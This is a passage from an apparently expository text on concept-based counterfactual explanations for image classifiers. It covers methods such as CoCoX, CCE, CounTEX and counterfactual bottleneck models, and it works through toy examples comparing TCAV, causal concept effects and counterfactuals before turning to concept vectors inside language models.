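A conceptual counterfactual starts from one prediction, usually a mistake, and searches a list of concepts for the changes that would correct it, whereas estimating a causal concept effect starts from a chosen concept. The best-known methods use concept vectors to change the image's activation, not the image itself, then run the upper part of the network on the result. This requires no image generator, but it leaves no edited image to check.

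### Fault-lines

*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) looks for a "fault-line", the smallest set of concepts whose addition or deletion would make the network choose another specified class. For example, in the follow-up *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), changing "dog" to "thylacine" (an extinct striped marsupial) requires adding stripes, while changing "goat" to "sheep" requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

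The method finds its own concepts by selecting the image regions that matter most to each class, grouping regions with similar activations, and treating each group as a concept with its own CAV. It uses conceptual sensitivity to identify which concepts are relevant to the two classes, then searches for a few changes to the activation that would make the network prefer the new class. The researchers applied the method to 80 classes of everyday photographs and obtained 57 concepts after removing noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand.

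They also tested whether the explanations help people. They divided participants with no background in computer vision into groups of 12. Each group studied 25 pictures with the network's predictions and one type of explanation, then tried to predict the network's answers on 8 new pictures. The scores were 21% without explanations, 50% with TCAV, 51% with a counterfactual method based on image regions, and 69% with fault-lines. The fault-lines score rose to 72% when the system also chose which alternative class to show each person.

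The groups were small, and the manual cleaning probably helped. The study also measures usefulness more than faithfulness. If a network is usually right, a sensible list of concepts can help people predict its answers even when the network relies on something else.

### How CCE finds the changes

In conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), the method of Abid and colleagues, the analyst supplies the concepts and does not need the network's training data. Let $a$ be the activation of a misclassified picture and $v_i$ the CAV for concept $i$, with length 1. The SVM behind the CAV gives the picture a score

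$$s_i = v_i \cdot a + b_i,$$

which is its distance from the boundary. A positive score means that the SVM detects the concept. The researchers kept 168 of their 170 concepts, those whose SVMs were at least 70% accurate on held-out pictures.

The same step length can be large for one concept and small for another, because examples of some concepts lie much further from the boundary. CCE therefore multiplies each CAV by $m_i$, the highest score among the examples. A weight of 1 on "redness" then means adding as much redness as the reddest example has.

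CCE adds a weighted sum of these scaled vectors to the activation. It looks for the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$L\Big(y,\ h\big(a + \textstyle\sum_i w_i m_i v_i\big)\Big) + 0.1\,\lVert w\rVert_1 + 0.01\,\lVert w\rVert_2.$$

Here $h$ is the upper part of the network and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$, so it falls from 3.0 to 0.1 as that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The next term adds up the absolute values of the weights, which keeps the explanation short by pushing a weight towards zero unless its concept lowers the loss by more than about 0.1 per unit of weight. The last term discourages large weights.

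The weights also have bounds, which prevent CCE from adding a concept that the picture already contains, or more of it than any example had:

$$w_i \le \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i > 0, \\ (m_i - s_i)/m_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the stripiest example scores 4 and the picture scores −1, the largest possible weight is 1.25, which brings the picture's score to exactly 4. Similar lower bounds prevent CCE from removing a concept that is already absent. If $n_i$ is the lowest score among the examples, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of $(n_i - s_i)/m_i$ for a concept that is present. (Abid and colleagues print $n_i$ in the denominator, which would make this bound positive and is probably a slip.)

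The search uses gradient descent. After each step, it moves any weight that has crossed a bound back to that bound. The search takes less than 0.3 seconds per picture on a single processor.

Abid and colleagues call the three aims correctness (the label changes to the right one), sparsity (few concepts change) and validity (the amounts are realistic). Other authors often use "validity" for the first aim. The loss encourages correctness but does not guarantee it, because the bounds and penalties can stop the search before the label changes.

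In the main CCE example, a network mislabels a faintly striped zebra as an "African hunting dog". "Stripes" gets a large positive weight, so adding stripes would make "zebra" more likely. "Polka dots" and "dog" get negative weights, so removing them would also help. With these bounds, a positive weight implies that the SVM did not detect the concept in the picture, and a negative weight implies that it did. The SVM's errors therefore affect CCE's explanations. If the SVM wrongly detects snow in a photograph, CCE cannot identify missing snow as a reason for the network's mistake.

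### Twenty networks with planted shortcuts

To test CCE against a known answer, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each network's training data, one class always appeared with the same concept. For example, every dog in one network's training data was in snow. That network later recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs not in snow.

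For each network, they took 50 misclassified pictures of the affected class that lacked the extra concept. They checked whether CCE ranked that concept among the top three explanations for each mistake. The table shows the median rank for each network, averaged over the 20 networks.

| Method | Planted concept in top three | Rank of planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE, all concepts together | 95% | 1.9 |
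| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CoCoX, adapted | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE on a network without the shortcut | 4% | 32 |
| Random choice | 2% | 83 |
| Conceptual sensitivity of the single picture | 0.3% | 77 |

The one-at-a-time version adds each scaled CAV separately and ranks the concepts by how much the probability of the correct class rises. Its lower average comes mostly from one network, trained on dogs with chairs, where it found the chair in 36% of cases, compared with 98% for the full method. On the other 19 networks, both versions averaged 94%. The full method did better on six of the 20 networks and the one-at-a-time version on seven. The full method's joint search therefore adds little when the task is to find one strong shortcut.

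The bounds are more useful when there are two concepts. Abid and colleagues trained a network on dogs that appeared either with water or with a bed. When the network misclassified a picture, the simple version suggested adding both concepts, even if the dog was already in water. With the bounds, the score for the concept already present dropped. They show this on selected pictures and do not measure how often it happens.

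The 73% for CoCoX comes from a reconstruction that Abid and colleagues wrote because the published code did not include the algorithm and the paper did not give its settings. Their version uses their own optimiser and leaves out the separate lists of concepts for each class.

The network without the shortcut is an important control because CCE might simply rank highly whatever concept the picture lacks. For 17 of the 20 combinations, the planted concept never reached the top three on the control network. For birds and water, however, water reached the top three in 66% of pictures even without the shortcut, so finding it there is weak evidence of a planted shortcut.

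A high rank is also weak evidence that a network relies strongly on a concept. CCE found buildings in every misclassified elephant picture, although buildings changed accuracy on elephants by only 10 points. Grass changed accuracy on dogs by 40 points, but CCE found it in 70% of cases.

These shortcuts were extreme because every training picture of the class contained the extra concept. In a follow-up, Abid and colleagues reduced that share and found that CCE still identified the concept in most scenarios when at least about 20% of the pictures contained it. They also adapted the method to find one set of weights for a batch of mistakes, which gives a global explanation. The batch version averages the bounds over the pictures, so it can add the water concept to some pictures that already contain water.

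In another test, the researchers changed the pictures themselves, gradually turning 25 pictures of Granny Smith apples grey. The widely used network they tested had learned the class "Granny Smith" from colour photographs of green apples. As the pictures lost their colour, the probability of "Granny Smith" fell and CCE's weight for "greenness" rose. This is good evidence for CCE, but only on one concept, because the researchers knew exactly what had caused each mistake.

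### Why the 0.3% is not a verdict on TCAV

The last row of the table ranks the concepts by the size of their conceptual sensitivity on one picture, whereas a TCAV score uses only the signs of the sensitivities across a whole class. Abid and colleagues note that the measure is not designed to explain a single input. The comparison also uses CAVs of length 1, while CCE scales each CAV by the range of its examples.

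The choice of layer makes the result even harder to interpret. Abid and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network, so the upper part is linear up to the logits. A step of length $m_i$ along a CAV then changes a logit by exactly $m_i$ times the conceptual sensitivity. The one-at-a-time version of CCE therefore uses nearly the same information as conceptual sensitivity, apart from the scale. Scale alone seems unlikely to move the planted concept from about 2nd place to about 77th, so the baseline may differ in some other way.

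TCAV could not have ranked the concepts at this layer, because every score would be 0 or 1 and many concepts would tie for first. A fairer test would use an earlier layer and check whether snow's score for "dog" stands out from the scores of other concepts.

### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues then applied CCE to medical networks whose shortcuts nobody had introduced on purpose. The first network classified skin photographs into 114 conditions with 20% accuracy. Its data for allergic contact dermatitis contained 259 pictures of the lightest skin tones and only 24 of dark skin. In 23 of the 24 misclassified test pictures of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative weights, which means that, according to CCE, lighter skin would have made the correct diagnosis more likely.

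This fits the imbalance in the data, but does not show that the imbalance caused the mistakes. It would help to know whether "dark skin type" gets equally negative weights for conditions with balanced data. For other pictures, CCE's explanations included blur, a distant view or hair on the skin, which a dermatologist found plausible. They also sometimes included "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think the vectors for these concepts may resemble relevant skin textures, and that users can easily discard them. But a user who discards the implausible concepts will be left with a plausible explanation whether or not it is right.

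The second network detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It had learned from frontal X-rays at one hospital, and the researchers tested it on images from another that included side views. In all 150 side-view mistakes they examined, "lateral view" had the most negative weight. The agreement is striking, but the researchers learned only a handful of X-ray concepts, such as view, gender and two other conditions, so there were few plausible alternatives to "lateral view".

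### When the right concept is missing

CCE can only use the concepts in its bank. To see what happens when the right one is missing, Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from the bank and repeated their test on the 20 networks.

For dogs and beds, the top five concepts were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which make the missing concept easy to guess. For dogs and snow, they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. For elephants and buildings, they were horse, cow, pedestal, car and bucket. Abid and colleagues see hints of the missing concept in almost all the scenarios. However, an analyst who did not already know the answer would have trouble inferring snow from "headlight". The weights also do not indicate that the best explanation is missing.

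### Whether the changed activation could exist

CCE can remove "lateral view" from an activation with simple arithmetic, but no edit would remove it from the X-ray itself, so the patient would need another X-ray. More generally, CCE may produce an activation that no image could produce.

For example, the layer used in the animal experiments averages values after the network has set any negative ones to zero, so a real photograph never produces a negative entry. If an entry is 0.2 and the weighted concept vectors lower it by 0.5, it becomes −0.3. CCE's bounds do not prevent this, because they limit only the concept scores.

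They also limit each concept separately. Suppose the CAVs for "green" and "grass" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the highest score for each is 4. Starting from a picture that scores zero on both, CCE may add enough of each concept to raise that concept's own score by 4. Because the CAVs overlap, the score for "green" then rises to $4 + 0.8 \times 4 = 7.2$, well above the greenest example's 4.

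An activation that no real input could produce may still be useful. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, argue that a changed text representation can meet Pearl's definition of a counterfactual even when no plausible text corresponds to it. They compare their results with a classifier's predictions on texts that people have rewritten. The same standard makes sense for images, where the changed activation should lead to the same prediction as an edited picture whenever a real edit is possible.

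CCE may fail this test because it changes activations along SVM vectors. In the earlier example with shared background noise, its counterfactual would remove the stripes, although they have no effect on the logit. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by intervening along the encoding direction.

### Weight that moves between similar concepts

When two CAVs are nearly the same, CCE can replace one concept with the other. Suppose "green" and "grass" have identical CAVs, and a picture needs a step of length 4 along them. If the highest scores are 4 for "green" and 5 for "grass", the step requires a weight of 1 on "green" but only 0.8 on "grass". The penalty is then smaller for "grass", only because its examples include a more extreme picture. If the highest scores were equal, the last term of the formula would be smallest when the weight was split evenly.

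*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, which introduced a rival method called CounTEX, reports an error of this kind, in which CCE gives "grass" a high weight for a picture that is green but contains no grass. Many of the pictures that define "green" in CCE's bank show grass, and most of the pictures that define "grass" are green.

The researchers also drew two random sets of 30 positive and 30 negative pictures for each concept from CCE's own collection. The two CAVs for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73. When they ran CCE with each set of CAVs, the concept rankings had a very low correlation.

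This seems hard to reconcile with CCE finding the planted concept 95% of the time. One reason may be that CCE's bank used 100 pictures of each kind, which should make the CAVs more stable. The correlation is also computed over every concept in the bank, and the sparsity penalty keeps most weights near zero, where small differences can reorder them. A strong shortcut could still come first each time, but the lower ranks are much less trustworthy, as is the order of two similar concepts.

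### Concepts defined by text

CounTEX derives concept directions from text, so it needs no example pictures. It uses CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions to vectors in the same space, where a caption lies close to the pictures it describes. To get a direction for stripes, CounTEX subtracts CLIP's vector for "a photo of object" from its vector for "a photo of striped object".

The classifier's activation space differs from CLIP's, so CounTEX trains two small networks to translate between them. One converts the picture's activation into CLIP's space, where the search adds the text directions. The other converts the result back, and the classifier's last layer makes a prediction from it. A further penalty keeps the changed vector close to the original.

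Adding a new concept therefore takes almost no work, and nobody has to choose the pictures that define it. But CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, where grass is also usually green, so its directions may contain associations like that one. The researchers train the two translation networks to recover the original activation after translating it there and back, but any remaining translation error could affect the prediction too.

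The researchers checked one CounTEX explanation by editing the image. A classifier had labelled a hippopotamus "rhinoceros", and CounTEX suggested adding water and removing the field. When they replaced the background with water, the classifier gave the correct label. Every conceptual counterfactual needs this kind of check, but this was a single example, and the classifier was built on CLIP itself, so the check did not test the translation between CLIP and other classifiers.

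*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* applies a similar idea to medical classifiers, using a model that links images with text. Its method is also called CoCoX but differs from the fault-line method.

### Turning the change into a picture

People can judge whether a change is realistic if the method produces an image. Optimising the pixels directly works poorly, because changes too small to see are often enough to change a prediction. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. They also filter out the parts of the classifier's gradient that conflict with the diffusion model's direction towards the new class. Viewers can see what changed in the resulting image, but they still have to name the concept themselves.

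Adding a CAV to an image's compressed code and decoding the result changes the image along a concept named in advance. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress chest X-rays and reconstruct them. Adding the vector for an enlarged heart makes the heart bigger in the decoded image, and subtracting it makes the heart smaller.

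The researchers measured how well the changed area overlapped with the area doctors had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For enlarged hearts, their best vector scored 0.36, compared with 0.29 for an older method that follows a classifier's gradient. For collapsed lung tissue, their best vector scored 0.04 and the older method 0.10. Both scored below 0.01 for small nodules. They suspect that the autoencoder loses small details and that a single vector cannot represent a feature that appears in different places.

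A more basic limitation is that the CAV belongs to the autoencoder and not to a diagnostic classifier, so the images show how the autoencoder represents the concept. To find out whether a classifier uses the concept, someone would have to run the classifier on the decoded images.

Oueslati and colleagues (2026) build a layer of named concepts into a diffusion model. The user sets a concept to the desired value, and the model changes the relevant parts of the picture. When they added smiles to faces from CelebA, a separate classifier detected the smile in 97.9% of the results, compared with 99.8% for an earlier diffusion method. But the pictures stayed closer to the originals, with 31% less average change per pixel. A face detector failed on 2.4% of the results, compared with 3.8% for the earlier method.

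The 97.9% measures how often the requested smile appeared, not whether smiling influences another prediction, such as a person's apparent age.

The new method also does not always make the requested change. When the researchers tried to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA, a beard appeared in only 1.3% of the results, compared with 74.8% for the older method. Oueslati and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the older method's pictures looked unnatural. However, rare combinations can be the most informative ones for an audit. For example, testing whether a classifier recognises women by the absence of a beard requires a picture of a woman with a beard.

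Even a good generator can produce many versions of the same change. Bjøru and colleagues therefore generate several older versions of a face that a classifier has labelled "young", then estimate the probability that the classifier would label the person "old". They call this the probability of sufficiency. It measures how reliably the change alters the prediction, which a single picture cannot show. In one of their examples, the classifier still labelled the face "young" after the change.

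### Networks trained to give counterfactuals

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from that list alone. This removes the doubt about directions, because changing a concept means overwriting a value that the last step uses.

*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini et al., 2024) trains such a network to produce a second list of concepts, one that would lead to a class the user requests. Training uses random alternative classes as the requests, and the network learns to generate lists that give the requested class and stay close to the original list. In the paper's example, a knee X-ray shows a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the network predicts grade 2 arthritis. The counterfactual for grade 1 keeps the bone spurs and removes the narrow joint space.

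On three datasets, the second list led to the requested class 98.5% of the time on average, compared with 94.3% for the best of four existing methods applied to an ordinary bottleneck model. On a set of bird photographs with 118 concepts and 200 classes, the new network reached 99.0%, and the existing methods reached between 66.2% and 95.2%. The new network took only a few seconds on this dataset, while the slowest methods took up to a few hours.

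This training changes the network as well as its explanations. In one experiment, the researchers made an object's colour strongly correlated with its class. The causal concept effect of colour was 0.17 in an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.02 in the new one. They think this happens because a counterfactual that changes few concepts makes the network rely mainly on the decisive ones.

That may be a good reason to build a network this way, but such a network cannot explain the mistakes of a classifier that a hospital already uses. The low effect of colour appears to have been measured by overwriting colour in the concept list. Recolouring the picture itself could have a larger effect if the network's predictions of shape also depend on colour.

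## Where the three measures agree and where they part

When the slope, the average effect and the counterfactual disagree about a trained network, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a bad CAV, a poor image editor or a real difference between the measures. In a model with only one or two numbers, we can compute all three measures exactly, so any disagreement comes from a real difference between them.

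### A case where all three agree

Suppose the upper part of a network is linear, so the logit is $h(a) = w \cdot a + b$. Suppose also that adding stripes to any picture moves its activation by the same vector $u$, and that the CAV is parallel to $u$, so $v = u/\lVert u \rVert$. The conceptual sensitivity is then the same for every picture:

$$S = w \cdot v = \frac{w \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert}.$$

If $a_0$ is the activation of a picture without stripes, the causal effect on the logit is

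$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[h(a_0 + u) - h(a_0)] = w \cdot u = \lVert u \rVert\, S.$$

The individual effect is also $w \cdot u$ for every picture. A one-concept counterfactual that takes a step of length $t$ along the CAV changes the logit by

$$h(a + tv) - h(a) = tS = \frac{t}{\lVert u \rVert}\,\text{CaCE}.$$

For example, let $w = (2, 1)$ and $u = (3, 4)$. The length of $u$ is 5, the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is 2 and the effect on the logit is 10. If the network predicts "zebra" for positive logits, a picture with a logit of −4 needs a step longer than 2 along the CAV to change the prediction. A step of 2 is 40% of the shift that adding stripes would cause.

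The three measures are proportional for one concept, but they can rank two concepts differently because $\lVert u \rVert$ differs between concepts. If a second concept has a sensitivity of 4 but shifts the activation by a length of 1, its effect is 4, and it ranks first by sensitivity but second by effect. The TCAV score is 1 for both concepts, so it doesn't separate them.

The agreement in size also holds only for logits. Goyal and colleagues compute CaCE from probabilities, and the same change in a logit can change a probability by a large or small amount. In a two-class network, raising a logit from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. The signs still agree, but the sizes are no longer proportional.

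A linear upper part also reveals what the difference of means measures. Without rescaling the CAV to length 1, the sensitivity is

$$w \cdot (\bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}) = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-},$$

where $\bar{h}_{+}$ and $\bar{h}_{-}$ are the average logits of the examples with and without the concept. This is the non-causal baseline CONEXP, computed for the logit on the probe set. It equals the causal effect if the two sets of examples differ, on average, only in the concept. If they also differ in something else that affects the logit, the slope is confounded in exactly the way CONEXP is.

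### How realistic the conditions are

The first condition, a linear upper part, holds at the last hidden layer of many networks, including those that Abid and colleagues retrained. The second, an identical shift for every picture, is much less likely to hold, because stripes on a distant zebra change less of the picture than stripes on a close one. But when the upper part is linear, the average effect depends only on the average shift, so a CAV parallel to the average shift is enough for the average effect, though not for the effects on individual pictures.

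The third condition, that the CAV is parallel to the shift, can fail even if the CAV detects the concept perfectly. Bai and colleagues prove that infinitely many changes to an activation can raise a concept by the same small amount. One such change might affect only an object's colour, while another affects both its colour and its shape.

If the directions differ, as in the earlier example with shared background noise, stripes can change the activation and the activation can change the logit without stripes affecting the logit. Causation is not always transitive. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

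The remaining examples assume a perfect CAV and perfect edits, and change only how the output depends on the concepts.

### An output that has levelled off

Let $a$ be the amount of striping in a picture, from 0 to 1, and let the network's output be

$$y = \min(2a, 1).$$

The output rises until the picture is half striped and then stays at 1. The slope is 0 for a fully striped zebra, but removing all the stripes lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the causal effect is 1. If the network predicts "zebra" for outputs above 0.5, a counterfactual has to remove at least three quarters of the stripes to change the prediction.

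All three results are correct. The slope shows that slightly more striping would not help, the effect shows that the output depends on having stripes, and the counterfactual shows how much striping this picture could lose. It would be wrong to read the zero slope as "stripes do not matter". The TCAV score can mislead even more, because if every zebra picture is fully striped, the score is 0, which could be read as stripes counting against the class.

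Repeating the test with new random examples would not expose the problem. Sensitivities near zero can make TCAV scores unstable, but here the gradient is exactly zero, so the score is 0 in every run. *α-TCAV* assigns such inputs a neutral vote of 0.5, which avoids suggesting a negative influence but still does not reveal the effect.

A counterfactual search can also fail where the output is flat. If the search uses gradient descent and starts from the unchanged activation, the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. Trying several step lengths works better. Removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the stripes gives outputs of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.

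*Best of both worlds* proposes a measure that takes the whole path into account. Its "integrated conceptual sensitivity" adds up slopes between a baseline activation and the real one. In our example, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path from 0 to 1 and 0 over the second half, so the total is

$$2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

which matches the causal effect. If the baseline is the real activation minus some amount of the CAV, the measure is exactly the difference between the two outputs, so there is no need to add up slopes. The choice of baseline matters, though. Starting from a half-striped picture would give 0.

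### A slope too small to matter

Now let the output be $y = 0.001a$. The slope is 0.001 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.0. The causal effect of going from no stripes to full stripes is 0.001. No counterfactual can bring the output above 0.5, because that would take more than 500 times the striping of a fully striped picture.

TCAV correctly measures the direction and consistency of the influence. But an auditor usually wants to know whether the influence is large enough to matter, and the causal effect measures its size. The significance test does not help with this, since the TCAV score is 1.0 in every run.

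Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. *Best of both worlds* describes a small network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data where colour was independent of orientation. The network reached 100% test accuracy, but TCAV still gave colour significant scores in two of the three layers. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, and colour's influence appeared positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. The integrated measure gave no significant scores for colour.

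Colour and orientation were independent in this dataset, so a correlation between them is unlikely to explain the scores. More likely causes are a tiny but real response to colour, or a CAV distorted by shared noise.

TCAV scores also understated large differences in causal effect in Goyal and colleagues' photographs of bathrooms and showers with a pasted object. In three of their networks, the true effects were 0.13, 0.33 and 0.69, and the TCAV scores were 0.72, 0.94 and 1.00. The scores put the networks in the right order, but the middle network's score is almost as high as the last one's, with less than half the effect.

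### Effects that cancel

With two concepts, the measures can disagree even if the slope equals the individual effect on every picture. Consider a network that flags unsuitable clothing. It outputs 1 if a picture shows snow without a coat or a coat without snow, and 0 otherwise. This rule is called exclusive-or. If $a$ stands for snow and $b$ for a coat, we can write it as

$$y = a + b - 2ab.$$

The slope for snow is $1 - 2b$. It does not depend on $a$, so it is also the individual effect of adding snow. The table compares this rule with an either-or rule, $y = a + b - ab$, which outputs 1 if at least one concept is present.

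| First concept, $a$ | Second concept, $b$ | Exclusive-or output | Slope for $a$ | Either-or output | Slope for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the four kinds of picture are equally common. Under exclusive-or, adding snow raises the output by 1 for people without coats and lowers it by 1 for people with coats, so the CaCE of snow is 0. The TCAV score for the flagged class is 0.5, because the slope is positive for one of the two kinds of flagged picture and negative for the other. Snow would fail the usual significance test and be discarded as a concept with no consistent influence.

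Yet changing the snow reverses the output for every picture, and a counterfactual for any single picture shows that reversal. We can correctly conclude from the CaCE that making every scene snowy would not change the number of flagged pictures. Someone planning for winter may need to know this, but it doesn't show that the network ignores snow.

The CaCE of zero depends on the mix of pictures, as any CaCE does. If only 10% of the people wore coats, it would be $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Reported separately, the effect is −1 for people with coats and 1 for people without, whatever the mix. A histogram of the individual effects would show two groups even if the analyst did not know which second concept matters. Counting how often an edit changes the prediction in either direction, as Jung and colleagues did for faces, also avoids the cancellation.

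### Two concepts that are each enough

Suppose a skin-cancer network has learned two shortcuts, and predicts melanoma if a picture contains a ruler or pen marks. This is the either-or rule in the table. If a picture contains both, removing just one leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. An auditor who edits out one object at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

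Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example Mueller discusses, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without the first rock, and also without the second, but it seems wrong to conclude that neither rock broke it.

If pen marks and rulers each appear in half of the pictures, independently of each other, the CaCE of rulers is 0.5. Adding a ruler raises the output by 1 when there are no pen marks and by 0 when there are. The average is correct, but it would also be 0.5 if every output rose by 0.5. Changing both concepts together gives an effect of 1, which here equals the sum of the separate effects. If each concept appeared in 80% of the pictures, each separate effect would be only 0.2, while the joint effect would still be 1.

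The TCAV score for rulers is misleading. Of the three kinds of picture in the melanoma class, only the one with a ruler and no pen marks has a positive slope. If the three kinds are equally common, the score is 1/3, below the neutral 0.5, although a ruler never lowers the output. With small random errors in the CAV, the picture with only pen marks would count as positive about half the time, so the average score would be 0.5. The smooth vote in *α-TCAV* would average about 0.67, because it counts the two zero slopes as neutral.

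Two other quantities help to describe this case. One is the probability of sufficiency, which Bjøru and colleagues calculate only over cases where both the concept and the outcome are absent:

$$P(Y_{do(C=1)} = 1 \mid C = 0,\ Y = 0).$$

The probability of sufficiency is 1 for rulers, since a picture that is not classified as melanoma cannot contain pen marks. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the concept would prevent the outcome, given that both are present. If half the pictures have pen marks, this is 0.5 for rulers. A ruler is therefore always enough for a melanoma prediction but often not needed. Under exclusive-or, both probabilities are 1 even though the CaCE is 0, because neither includes the cases where adding the concept lowers the output.

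Mueller recommends activating a candidate cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In our example, adding a ruler to a clean picture immediately reveals the shortcut. Mueller also recommends intervening on combinations of causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 170 concepts that Abid and colleagues started from form 14,365 pairs. Mueller therefore suggests a greedy search, which builds up a combination one element at a time. But a greedy search that only removes concepts could fail at the first step in our example, because no single removal has any effect.

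It is unclear how common pure overdetermination is. Mueller notes that causes inside neural networks usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect. Suppose the melanoma logit is 2 for a ruler plus 2 for pen marks, minus 1. The logit is then 3 with both, 1 with only one and −1 with neither. The model predicts melanoma when at least one is present, but removing the ruler always lowers the logit by 2. An auditor who looks at logits as well as labels would find both shortcuts.

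The networks that Abid and colleagues trained on pictures of dogs with either water or a bed may be closer to this additive case. The training used 50 pictures of each kind, and the final layer was linear. A trained network still misclassified some dogs already in water, so water was not always enough for the label "dog". For a correctly classified dog with both water and a bed, the analyst would need to try removing both.

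### Choosing a measure

The table lists what each method requires and a check for its most likely failures. The checks for CAVs include those Nicolson and colleagues recommend, such as comparing several layers and related concepts.

| | TCAV score | Causal concept effect | Conceptual counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | For what share of a class's inputs would a tiny step along the CAV raise the logit? | How much does the average output differ between giving every input the concept and removing it from every input? | Which concept changes would give this input a different prediction? |
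| Access needed | A layer's activations and gradients, and a probe set | The network's outputs, and a way to change the concept in the input | A layer's activations, the upper part of the network, and a CAV for each concept; usually gradients too |
| Main assumptions | The CAV is parallel to the shift that changing the concept causes, and small steps are representative of larger ones | The concept can change alone, the edits change nothing else, and the inputs are the relevant ones | The CAVs are parallel to the real shifts, the changed activation is realistic, and the list includes the right concepts |
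| Typical failure | A score of 1 for a negligible effect, or 0 when the output has levelled off | An average near zero when large individual effects cancel | No single removal changes the prediction because another concept is also sufficient |
| Check | Take steps of several lengths and record the change in the logit; compare layers and related concepts | Plot the individual effects and split them by other concepts; test the editor with edits that should have no effect | Add concepts as well as removing them, change them in pairs, and confirm the result by editing the input |

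## Concept vectors inside language models

The comparison so far has covered networks that produce one activation per layer for each input and one logit per class. Language models usually do neither. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token, so an 80-token review has 80 activations per layer. The output may be a star rating, a probability for every possible next token, or an answer several paragraphs long. Anyone using a CAV here must therefore choose which vectors to read and what counts as a change in the output.

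### Where in the text to look

In most current language models, a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compare "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". The vector for "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later. Analysts therefore often use the last token's vector, which can depend on the whole text.

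In early layers, the last token can be the wrong place to read a word's concept vector, because little information about the word has yet reached other positions. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) therefore averaged the vectors at the word's own tokens to get concept vectors for words such as "Jupiter" from the first layers of Gemma 3, which takes both text and images. They then subtracted the average vector of 100 unrelated words to remove what all words have in common. To check the results, they generated images whose activations matched the concept vectors. Another model, told that each picture showed an animal, named the right one for more than half of the animal images made from layer 1.

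A concept may also appear in only a few words of a long text. Suppose one token in a 50-token review has a concept score of 10 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.2, which is easy to miss, while the maximum is 10. But the maximum is more sensitive to noise, since a longer text is more likely to contain a token that scores high by chance.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied which tokens reliably indicate a concept. They scored each token by the dot product of its vector with a concept vector, then compared tokens inside labelled examples of the concept with tokens from inputs that lacked it. In one image collection, where each token is a patch of a picture, only about 40% of the patches showing a concept stood out clearly from patches in pictures without it, even at the best layer. However, most pictures with the concept had at least one patch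 that did.

The researchers call these extreme tokens SuperActivators. In three text collections, a detector that used only the highest-scoring tokens had F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). Averaging all tokens gave 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28, and using only the last token gave 0.42, 0.45 and 0.21. The detector did worse when it also used tokens that scored below the level normally reached by the top 5–10% of tokens with the concept.

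Their explanation involves attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Some attention units take input from a concept direction and add their output along the same direction. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of such a unit, differences between the tokens' scores grow from layer to layer. If a few tokens already score far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. With enough layers, the high scores would even out again, but real networks seem to end before that happens.

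Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the opposite ranking. In all three language models they tested, the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum over tokens did. This is probably because truth and overall sentiment belong to the whole text, whereas an emotion or a topic may appear in a single sentence. The pooling rule should therefore suit the concept, and papers need to report which rule they used. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for concept vectors, describes its pooling rule as a maximum in one place and an average in another.

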